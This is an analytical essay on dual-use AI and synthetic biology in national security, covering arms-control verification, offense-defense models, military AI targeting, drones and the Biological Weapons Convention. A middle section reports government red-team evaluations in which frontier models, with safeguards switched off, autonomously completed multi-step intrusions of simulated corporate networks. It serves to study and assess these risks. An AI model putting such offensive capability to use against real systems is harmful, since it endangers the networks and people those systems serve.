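# AI and biotechnology as dual-use tools of national security, and the problem of one-sided restraint

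## What dual use means for states, and why restraint is a problem

Frontier AI and synthetic biology give states tools for attack and defense, and often the same tool serves both purposes. An AI model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or use them to break into someone else's computers. A laboratory that studies a dangerous pathogen can work on a vaccine or on a weapon. A government worried about the consequences can decide to hold back, but with these technologies it may have no good way to find out whether its rivals are holding back too.

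Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a company's letters and search code for weaknesses. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, systems or organisms, including by making DNA to order. Biologists once depended on material they could isolate from living things, but a laboratory can now specify a genetic sequence on a computer and buy the molecule from a supplier.

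### A flaw-finder and a laboratory

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding security flaws. Defense One (2026) quoted officials who credited it with finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for wider release. Axios' sources said the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. The NSA both spies on foreign communications and helps protect US government networks, and Axios could not establish for which of these purposes it was using the model. Most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems.

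TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the agency starting with its own systems, moving on to Microsoft software and then, according to the Financial Times, exploring offensive operations. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the NSA has publicly confirmed this. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* observes that some of the NSA's own systems almost certainly run Microsoft products. Looking for flaws in those products is therefore routine security work, but foreign ministries use them too. Even an outsider who watched every step of the search would not know whether the agency meant to report a flaw or keep it secret, because that decision comes afterwards.

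Sergiev Posad-6 is a closed military research centre northeast of Moscow that worked on biological weapons during the Cold War. Satellite images showed new activity there a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in LB.ua's *WP reports construction of laboratory complex on territory of former bioweapons centre* (2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the Post counted ten new buildings, several with the hallmarks of laboratories for extremely dangerous pathogens. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that the site's commander calls it the backbone of Russia's biological defense and says its purpose is to develop medical protection for troops and civilians.

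He may be telling the truth. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Russia increases the size of its Soviet era biochemical weapons facility*, which summarizes the Post's reporting, US intelligence officials and weapons experts did not treat the images as conclusive evidence of offensive work, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look alike. Both may use high-containment rooms to keep pathogens from escaping.

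Accusations are easy to make under these conditions. Euromaidan Press' *Intelligence* reports a claim by Ukraine's military intelligence that Russia runs another secret laboratory complex on an island in Tver Oblast. Moscow has repeatedly made false claims of the same kind about Ukraine. Claims that a country at war makes about its enemy are weak evidence, but a photograph of a building cannot refute them.

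### Two meanings of one term

People use "dual use" in two ways. In the arms control literature, it usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that this covers almost all technology. Other writers mean technology that serves both attack and defense. It is best to use "dual use" only for the first meaning and "offensive and defensive" for the second.

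Outsiders know that the NSA and Sergiev Posad-6 belong to the security apparatus of their states, but they cannot see whether the work there serves attack or defense. With a commercial drug factory, the question is whether it does any military work at all. An inspector could answer one of these questions without answering the other. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty in force since 1975 that bans biological and toxin weapons, allows states to do protective research, so proof that a laboratory is military does not prove a violation.

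### Holding back, alone or by agreement

Restraint is a state's decision not to build, deploy or use a military capability it could have. A state can do this alone or together with its rivals. Restraint becomes asymmetric when one side holds back and the other does not, or may only be pretending to.

The security dilemma makes even well-meant preparation dangerous. Steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a government vaccinates its troops against a rare pathogen and builds a laboratory to study it. Its neighbour sees that the army could survive an outbreak and that someone could start one from the laboratory. If the neighbour then expands its own pathogen research, the first government has new grounds for worry. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states cooperate more easily when they can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. They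 cannot make that distinction with the flaw-finder or the laboratory.

States can try to solve this problem through arms control, which Vaynman and Volpe, following Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book, define as state efforts to negotiate controls over the possession or use of armaments. An agreement can cap the number of weapons, ban a weapon, or forbid only its use. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement. States verify with their own satellites and spies, with inspectors on the other side's territory, or with both.

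### Why some agreements are easier to check

States designing an agreement need enough information to catch a violation, but that information must not expose so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Andrew Coe and Vaynman analysed this trade-off in 2020. Vaynman and Volpe argue that dual use affects both sides of it, through two separate properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It sets how much monitoring an agreement needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

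- Physical characteristics. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns, and a cargo ship has neither.
- Development pathways. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can go on enriching it for a bomb.
- Deployment patterns. By the 1970s the superpowers kept their missiles in underground silos and launched civilian rockets from well-known sites above ground.
- Conversion speed. The longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

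Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces, and it determines what monitoring would expose. To assess it, Vaynman and Volpe look at the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread, and they score the military and civilian sides separately. Under an agreement to limit armed drones, for example, inspectors checking that a commercial factory isn't arming its drones would also learn about the drones' power systems, which a competitor would like to copy, and about how many military drones the country could build in a war. Inspectors in a nuclear plant learn a lot about nuclear plants but little about unrelated forces such as tank divisions.

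Combining the two properties gives four predictions.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects. Little extra monitoring needed, and little exposed by it. Example: long-range missiles after 1970. | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence, or restrict where and when inspectors may go. Example: warships. |
| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects. States accept intrusive inspections over a narrow range of activities. Example: nuclear technology. | A "dead zone". Checks strong enough to work expose too much. Example: cyber weapons. |

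To test this, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology with which states have armed themselves in the modern era. They listed 24 and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They graded each technology high or low on each property and split its history wherever a grade changed, which produced 29 episodes. Then they compared the predictions with the negotiating record. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the predictions, one moderately supports them, five are neutral, and none contradicts them.

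The episodes where a technology changed grade are more persuasive than the total. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space flight, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. The designs then diverged. Space rockets grew larger and kept using liquid fuel, while the missiles went into silos. During the arms limitation talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Other scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed the new clarity to the diverging rockets and launch sites.

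Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify as civilian or military. In the 1960s, American analysts could tell scientific satellites from military ones fairly well. Within a decade or so, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite could repair it or wreck it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. At one point the Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle but could not find a way to prove it. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration conceded that inspections might help but rejected them because of what they would disclose.

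### Where nuclear, biological and digital technologies fall

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the material that fuels a reactor can, with more processing, fuel a bomb. But the technology has few uses and is separate from the rest of the economy and the army. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is why states could accept international inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West German officials worried at the time that the Soviets would use inspections to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concerns about their security outside the nuclear programme.

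Military and civilian uses of biotechnology have always been hard to tell apart. The appendix to Vaynman and Volpe's study cites Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological warfare, who found that the capabilities for making biological weapons were virtually identical to those used in defensive programmes and legitimate civilian work. Biotechnology was a niche activity before the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, but it then became integrated into medicine and industry, while the weapons themselves stayed with small special units. This civilian integration places the later period in the dead zone. States still signed the BWC, but Vaynman and Volpe grade the case as moderate support for their theory because the treaty has no verification provisions and the Soviet Union violated it in ways that others struggled to detect.

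Chemical technology complicates that verdict. Like biotechnology after 1953, it is graded as hard to distinguish, little integrated in the military, and highly integrated in the civilian economy. But the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets left to protect, whereas biotechnology firms were guarding new discoveries. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the grades alone did not predict the outcome in either case.

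Cyber weapons are entirely in the dead zone. Attackers and defenders use the same scanning programs to find weak points in a network, and a bank may need the latest attack code to test its defenses. States have discussed limits on cyber weapons since the 1990s but have not agreed to ban them.

AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe counted only those that can be a weapon or carry one, leaving out components, supporting technologies and means of production. That rule also excluded semiconductors and high-performance computers, although a quick grading put both in the dead zone. In their conclusion, they predict that military AI systems will look like civilian ones, that the signs of their purpose will lie inside the code, and that states will refuse access to the code because so many other systems share it. For such technologies, they suggest rules on behaviour instead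 of limits on capability. They acknowledge that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

The scheme deserves some caution. The same two scholars graded the technologies and judged the outcomes. They left out engines and electricity, partly because states have little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of a treaty would not be evidence either way. Yet they kept motor vehicles, which armies turn into gun platforms, and counted them as strong support for the scheme, though the appendix records no attempt to limit them.

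Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology has an effect of its own, other things being equal. They do not try to explain why states want an agreement, or what the balance of power, domestic politics and enforcement contribute. They hold monitoring methods constant, so a better method of inspection could change the outlook for a technology even if the technology stayed the same. Their distinguishability is about telling civilian uses from military ones, so a technology could be highly distinguishable and still leave it unclear whether a military use is offensive or defensive.

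### The argument against holding back alone

A government may also have to decide whether to restrain itself when there is no agreement, or when it does not trust the one that exists. The usual argument against restraint in that situation can be explained with two states, A and B, and one capability, such as AI that finds software flaws or AI in the systems that direct nuclear forces.

1. The capability matters. If B has it and A does not, B gains a military advantage that A cannot make up by other means.
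2. A cannot give up the offensive use and keep all of the defensive one, because the same tools and skills serve both.
3. B has its own reasons to want the capability, and A's example will not change them.
4. A cannot reliably tell whether B is holding back. Watching from a distance misses too much, and B will refuse inspections close enough to settle the question.
5. If B turns out to have the capability after all, A will learn of it too late. The response window, the time between detecting such a breakout and the moment when A can no longer answer it, is shorter than the time A needs to rebuild what it gave up.
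6. Falling behind would cost A more than the dangers of having the capability, such as accidents with its own systems.
7. So A should hold back only if B does too, and A can check that it does.

Steps 1 to 6 are claims of fact or judgment about a particular capability, and they can hold for one capability and fail for another. Proponents often leave step 6 unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, because a weapon that endangers its owner may be worth giving up whatever the rival does. Step 1 can also fail. When the United States negotiated the BWC, it saw little military benefit in biological weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe suggest it therefore worried less about cheating. The Soviet Union judged the weapons differently and invested heavily in them.

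The security dilemma casts the most doubt on step 3. If B is arming mainly because it fears A's programme, A's restraint could change B's choice, provided B can see it.

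## How the same AI systems serve attack and defense

A state that considers giving up a means of attack needs to know how much defense it would also lose. That depends on the stage at which the work of attack and defense diverges. In cyber operations, military intelligence and drone warfare, attackers and defenders use the same AI for much of the same work, and their tasks diverge only at a late stage.

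### From a flaw to a patch or an intrusion

People who protect a network and people who break into it both begin by mapping the system, looking for a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Defenders need the exploit because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, and a working exploit shows which ones to fix first.

Defenders and attackers then do different work. The defender writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else, and gets everyone who runs the software to install it. The attacker enters the network and has to move from machine to machine, collect passwords and stay unnoticed. Companies also pay testers to stage whole intrusions and see whether anyone notices, so the attacker's steps have a defensive use too. But a state that only wants to protect its own networks has no need to keep a flaw secret from the manufacturer, or to plant hidden access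 in a foreign power grid. It could give up those practices, but it would still have the model, the staff and the exploits, and a rival would have only its word that it had stopped.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI models, spent two weeks using several of them to search a test version of its own research platform for security flaws. The team found and fixed a mistake in the cloud set-up that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. An intruder could have run the same search to find the mistake and kept it secret.

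### Who gains when both sides improve

If AI makes everyone better at finding flaws, it is unclear whether attackers or defenders benefit more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines a general version of this problem. Scholars had often expressed the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, as a fixed ratio. On that view, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, then $6 million should overcome $2 million, and proportional growth on both sides changes nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio shifts as both sides invest more.

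Their model for software assumes a system with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw that the attacker knows and the defender does not is a "zero day". The chance that the defender has missed any given flaw is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero days, as long as neither side puts in more effort than it takes to find all N.

The middle column below applies the formula to a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort. The right-hand column differs only in assuming that one in ten of the flaws the defender has found stays open because someone has not installed the patch.

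| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, original model | Flaws the attacker can use, one patch in ten missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

When attackers and defenders each put little effort into searching for flaws, they find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more openings. When both search hard enough, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, and the openings disappear. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A thin line of troops leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate, but a front has a limited length, and a large enough army can fill it.

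In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The first assumption may understate the defender's chances. If both sides use the same few AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps defense. The second assumption overstates the defender's chances, since developers keep writing new software. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run optimism is justified only if defenders find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

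In the main model, a flaw is also closed as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, the defender must still install every patch on every machine, because an attacker may need only one gap. Suppose an attacker knows ten flaws and the target has a 90 percent chance of having patched each one. If those chances are independent, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one flaw is still open. Using AI to find flaws faster does little for a hospital that cannot switch off its equipment to install updates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take systems offline if they cannot patch them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

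An attacker who gets in through one gap must still complete a long chain of further steps, and a defender who notices any of them may be able to stop the attack. The claim that an attacker needs only one gap therefore slightly understates the defender's chances.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

To measure how much of that chain an AI model can complete alone, AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and tells the model to attack them. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the range was a corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged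 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also solved a second range that the first version had failed to solve. By December 2026 AISI had a much harder range, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models solved it.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
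|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Zero Energy is a better test because AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The models started with a network connection and no login, and had to recover the stored password code of the research domain's chief administrator. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments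 and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, presumably from a single fast run. It also reports that AISI took five months to build and secure the range, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

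These results do not show that the models could do the same to a well-run government network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and nobody monitored the simulated network or responded to alarms. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the patches dated from before September 2026, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also lacked cloud services, real users and old equipment. Some of those absences made the attack easier, but the lack of old equipment probably made it harder, because old equipment usually helps an intruder.

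AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. That is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, but it doesn't cover how an attack would fare against active defenders. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh saying that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

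Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evasion. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI had announced in September, in *Path to Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. In OpenAI's 2025 wording, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A month before the announcement, the company had said only that it could not rule out that level. The designation is OpenAI's judgment under its own rules, and Irregular's result is a reason not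 to read it as proof that the model can defeat any target.

Evidence from real attacks is still limited. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the British attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions and kept many benefit claimants out of online services for days. The British government has not said who was behind it.

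### Giving defenders a head start

Developers have tried to separate defensive from offensive use by controlling who gets a model, and when. Under staged access, a developer gives its strongest cyber features first to organizations that maintain important software or protect networks, and opens them to others later, or not at all. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is an example. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the company announced the model alongside a programme called Project Glasswing. TRT Haber reports that OpenAI instead put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, and requires customers who want wider access to pass an additional security review.

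Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why giving defenders a head start could work. If defenders find eight of ten flaws before the attacker starts, an attacker who later finds five can expect only one that defenders have missed. If defenders had also found only five, the attacker could have expected 2.5. The benefit depends on defenders using the head start to install patches as well as find flaws.

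Vetting establishes who a customer is, but the same customer can use a system for both attack and defense. The NSA is one such customer, and a developer that gives it access for defense has little control over what happens to the flaws the agency finds. Safeguards in a public model face a similar problem, because a request for a working exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a thief.

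The head start is also short. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI's internal evaluations in 2025 found that these models trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the more recent lag at about four months, though it was about seven on one test, The Last Ones, for which AISI considers its evidence weaker. AISI has cautioned that open-weight models may not repeat the latest jumps as quickly. Still, a government would be unwise to plan on a lead of more than a few months.

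US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The article identifies no particular model or attack. His argument requires only that a Chinese model be good enough to exploit flaws that defenders have left open, even if it is not the best in the world.

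### One picture for warning and aiming

Armies collect satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals, and AI can combine them into one picture. The software detects an object, matches reports of it from different sensors, identifies it and follows its movements. These steps are the same whether people then use the results to warn soldiers or to aim weapons. For example, a radar that tracks an incoming shell can show where it will land, so that soldiers can take cover, and where it came from, so that gunners can fire back.

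Warning and targeting differ in how much error they can tolerate. A false warning sends people to a shelter for nothing, while a false target can get civilians killed. A state could therefore use an imperfect system to warn its troops but forbid them to aim weapons with it. That would be real restraint, but because it would be a rule in an operating manual, a rival could not see it and a commander could drop it overnight.

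Testing may not show how error-prone an AI system is. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that AI can fail abruptly in conditions unlike those in which its makers tested it. A targeting system tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics, and its operators may not notice. The danger grows if AI helps to assess an enemy's nuclear forces, for instance by locating missile submarines or interpreting warnings of a nuclear attack.

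Governments already use such systems in war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the American Project Maven and the Israeli system Lavender among those deployed. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 7, 2023, and the end of 2025, and the Pentagon has used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, in the US-Israeli war against Iran. The Israeli figure counts detections and does not show how many were correct or led to an attack. The article does not explain how the Pentagon used Claude, and summarizing reports for analysts is different from recommending what to bomb.

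The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, wants to shorten the time between gathering intelligence and striking a target. It says its AI strategy includes "battle management agents" and a project to turn intelligence into weapons faster. Speeding up this process also gives people less time to catch mistakes.

### Drones and the defenses against them

An attack drone has to navigate, recognize a target, track it and steer into it. A drone that hunts other drones has to do the same, so an engineer can reuse much of the software and train the recognition system on different images. Mother Jones reports that in many drones in the Ukraine war, AI takes control for the last 500 meters of the approach. This lets a drone finish its attack even if the enemy jams its radio link, and it would let an interceptor do the same.

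The hardware is sometimes easier to classify as offensive or defensive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, which finds a target and crashes into it, alongside LOCUST, an American laser for shooting down drones. A laser of that kind can't bombard a distant city, but an advancing army could take it along for protection, so even a purely defensive device can make an offensive easier.

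Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in numbers on both sides to affect missile and drone attacks differently. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles produce two hits on average, and a hundred produce twenty. Growth on both sides helps the attacker here because a ship cannot realistically surround itself with a wall of interceptors. Defensive drones might come closer to forming one, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several intruders in turn. Large swarms could then favor the attacker at first and the defender later, as with software flaws. They call this plausible but far from certain.

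A weapon of attack can also help a country defend itself. Ukraine, short of tanks and aircraft, turned to cheap drones. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that they account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties. Mother Jones reports that drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Both figures include drones that people steer by hand, so they measure the importance of drones, not of AI. Governments at the UN talks in Geneva have not yet agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

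### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. His stated reason was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him saying that Ukraine's lesson is that an army needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars.

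The command does not exist yet. Hegseth's memorandum of the same day created Project Agincourt to prepare it by October 1, 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can establish the command and then notify Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law. A department release of October 21, relayed in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), quotes the project's two leaders as saying that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and states that success will be measured by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a working solution that the forces can scale up.

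The Pentagon has put attack and defense in the same office. The unit that runs Project Agincourt oversees American unmanned systems in general, and Military Times reports that it has also taken over the task force for countering drones. More of the money goes to drones than to countering them. MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command* lists $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance program in the 2027 budget, another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems. A rival cannot tell from these figures how many of the drones would defend American forces, and it has good reason to prepare for those that would attack.

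### When a supplier refuses

Because private companies build frontier AI, a company can also try to restrain a state. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance with AI threatened democratic freedoms. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either, and that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out.

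Neither side conceded, and in late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of defense work. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar protections. Anthropic went to court, and the first rulings, in March and April, were preliminary and conflicting.

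Both sides had a serious argument. Elected governments, not companies, are supposed to decide how a country defends itself, but a manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable has good reason to say what it should not be used for. Anthropic's refusal was still a fragile form of restraint, because a competitor could take over the work. If that competitor had accepted weaker limits, the refusal would have changed little besides who supplied the model.

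The government's position also had a weakness. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, after the order to stop using its products, and Axios' sources said the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using it. A supplier's refusal has more force when no competitor has an equally good model, but several leading laboratories have similar capabilities, so that advantage may last only until a competitor's next release.

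## How biotechnology serves biological defense and biological weapons

No treaty covers most military uses of AI, but the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons. It still permits much of the work that could lead to a weapon, because defense requires the same work.

### A ban that depends on purpose

In Article I of the convention, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventing disease). They make the same promise about weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Under this approach, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, whether an agent is legal depends on what its owner wants it for and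 whether the amount fits that purpose.

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors can legally use tiny amounts of it to treat muscle spasms, but a military stockpile with no medical explanation would be illegal. Similarly, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the smallpox virus for research with World Health Organization approval.

The Biological Weapons Convention covers agents whatever their origin, so it would also cover one that somebody designed with AI next year. A list of banned pathogens would be easier to apply, but it would have gone out of date because the negotiators of the early 1970s could not name organisms that nobody had made yet. Without a list, an inspector who finds a pathogen in a freezer can identify it but cannot tell from that whether it is legal. The convention also sets no numerical limits on quantities,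 and Article I does not mention research, so states can disagree about when permitted research becomes forbidden development.

### Why defense needs dangerous agents

Researchers can test a flu vaccine by giving it to volunteers and counting how many catch flu, but they can't do this for a disease that is very rare and usually fatal. US regulators therefore accept evidence from animals for some vaccines and drugs, which requires researchers to infect animals with the pathogen. Developers also need to test detectors on the real organism, because a device tested only on a harmless substitute may miss the real one or give false alarms.

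Threat assessment is the part of biodefense closest to weapons work. Analysts study what an enemy could do, so that their government knows which vaccines to buy and which detectors to build. They can do some of this on paper. But if they hear that another country has a modified strain, the most convincing way to find out whether their vaccine still works is to test it against that strain, which they may have to make first.

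Governments sometimes limit risky biological research for their own safety. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, as saying that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. His examples include dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The case for this restraint depends little on what rivals do, because an accident in a country's own laboratory would probably harm its own people first.

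### The American projects disclosed in 2001

In September 2001, The New York Times reported on three secret US projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to find out whether a terrorist or a foreign state could do so unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make an anthrax strain like one that Russian scientists had modified and to test the American vaccine against it.

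The Bush administration said all three projects were lawful because their purpose was defensive. This argument is strongest for Jefferson, since the strain already existed abroad, the test needed little of it, and soldiers were receiving a vaccine that might not protect them against it. Bacchus produced nothing that could hurt anyone. The copied bomb was harder to defend, but officials pointed out that it had no fuse and that the testers did not fill it with dangerous germs.

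Critics replied that the exception for protective purposes appears only in the clause on agents and toxins, not in the clause on weapons and means of delivery, so on their reading a state may not build a germ bomb even to study it. Some officials in the Clinton administration, under which the work began, had worried about this. Defenders of the project could answer that the weapons clause covers only devices "designed" for hostile use, and the CIA did not intend to use its copy on anyone. But the copy reproduced a design that Soviet engineers had made for hostile use.

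Secrecy made these projects harder to justify. Parties to the BWC had agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefense programs, and the United States had not declared the projects. A few weeks before the disclosure, it had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections.

No court or treaty body ever ruled on the matter. The convention lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Based on the convention's text alone, Jefferson and Bacchus seem defensible and Clear Vision doubtful. But a rival that discovered another country's germ bomb, hidden factory and plan for modified anthrax would have had good reason to suspect a weapons program. Washington would probably have suspected one if it had found the same things in Russia or Iran.

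### What synthetic biology and AI add

Biotechnology most clearly helps defense by speeding up the design of vaccines and treatments. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the time in between, so AI that designs a vaccine or an antibody in an afternoon would save less time than one might expect. It could still help a great deal by proposing better candidates, so that fewer fail in trials.

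AI can also help with laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks linked GPT-5 to a laboratory that runs experiments automatically. Over six rounds, they tested about 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the ingredient cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. Cheaper protein would benefit vaccine makers, but it might also benefit someone who wanted to make a toxin.

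In August 2026, scientists from Stanford University and the Arc Institute published a study in which AI designed complete genomes for 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria, and viruses of this kind may become treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The study weakens the argument that whole viruses are too complicated for AI to design, though it does not show that AI can design one that makes people ill. Defenders would have no vaccine against a biological agent that no one had seen before.

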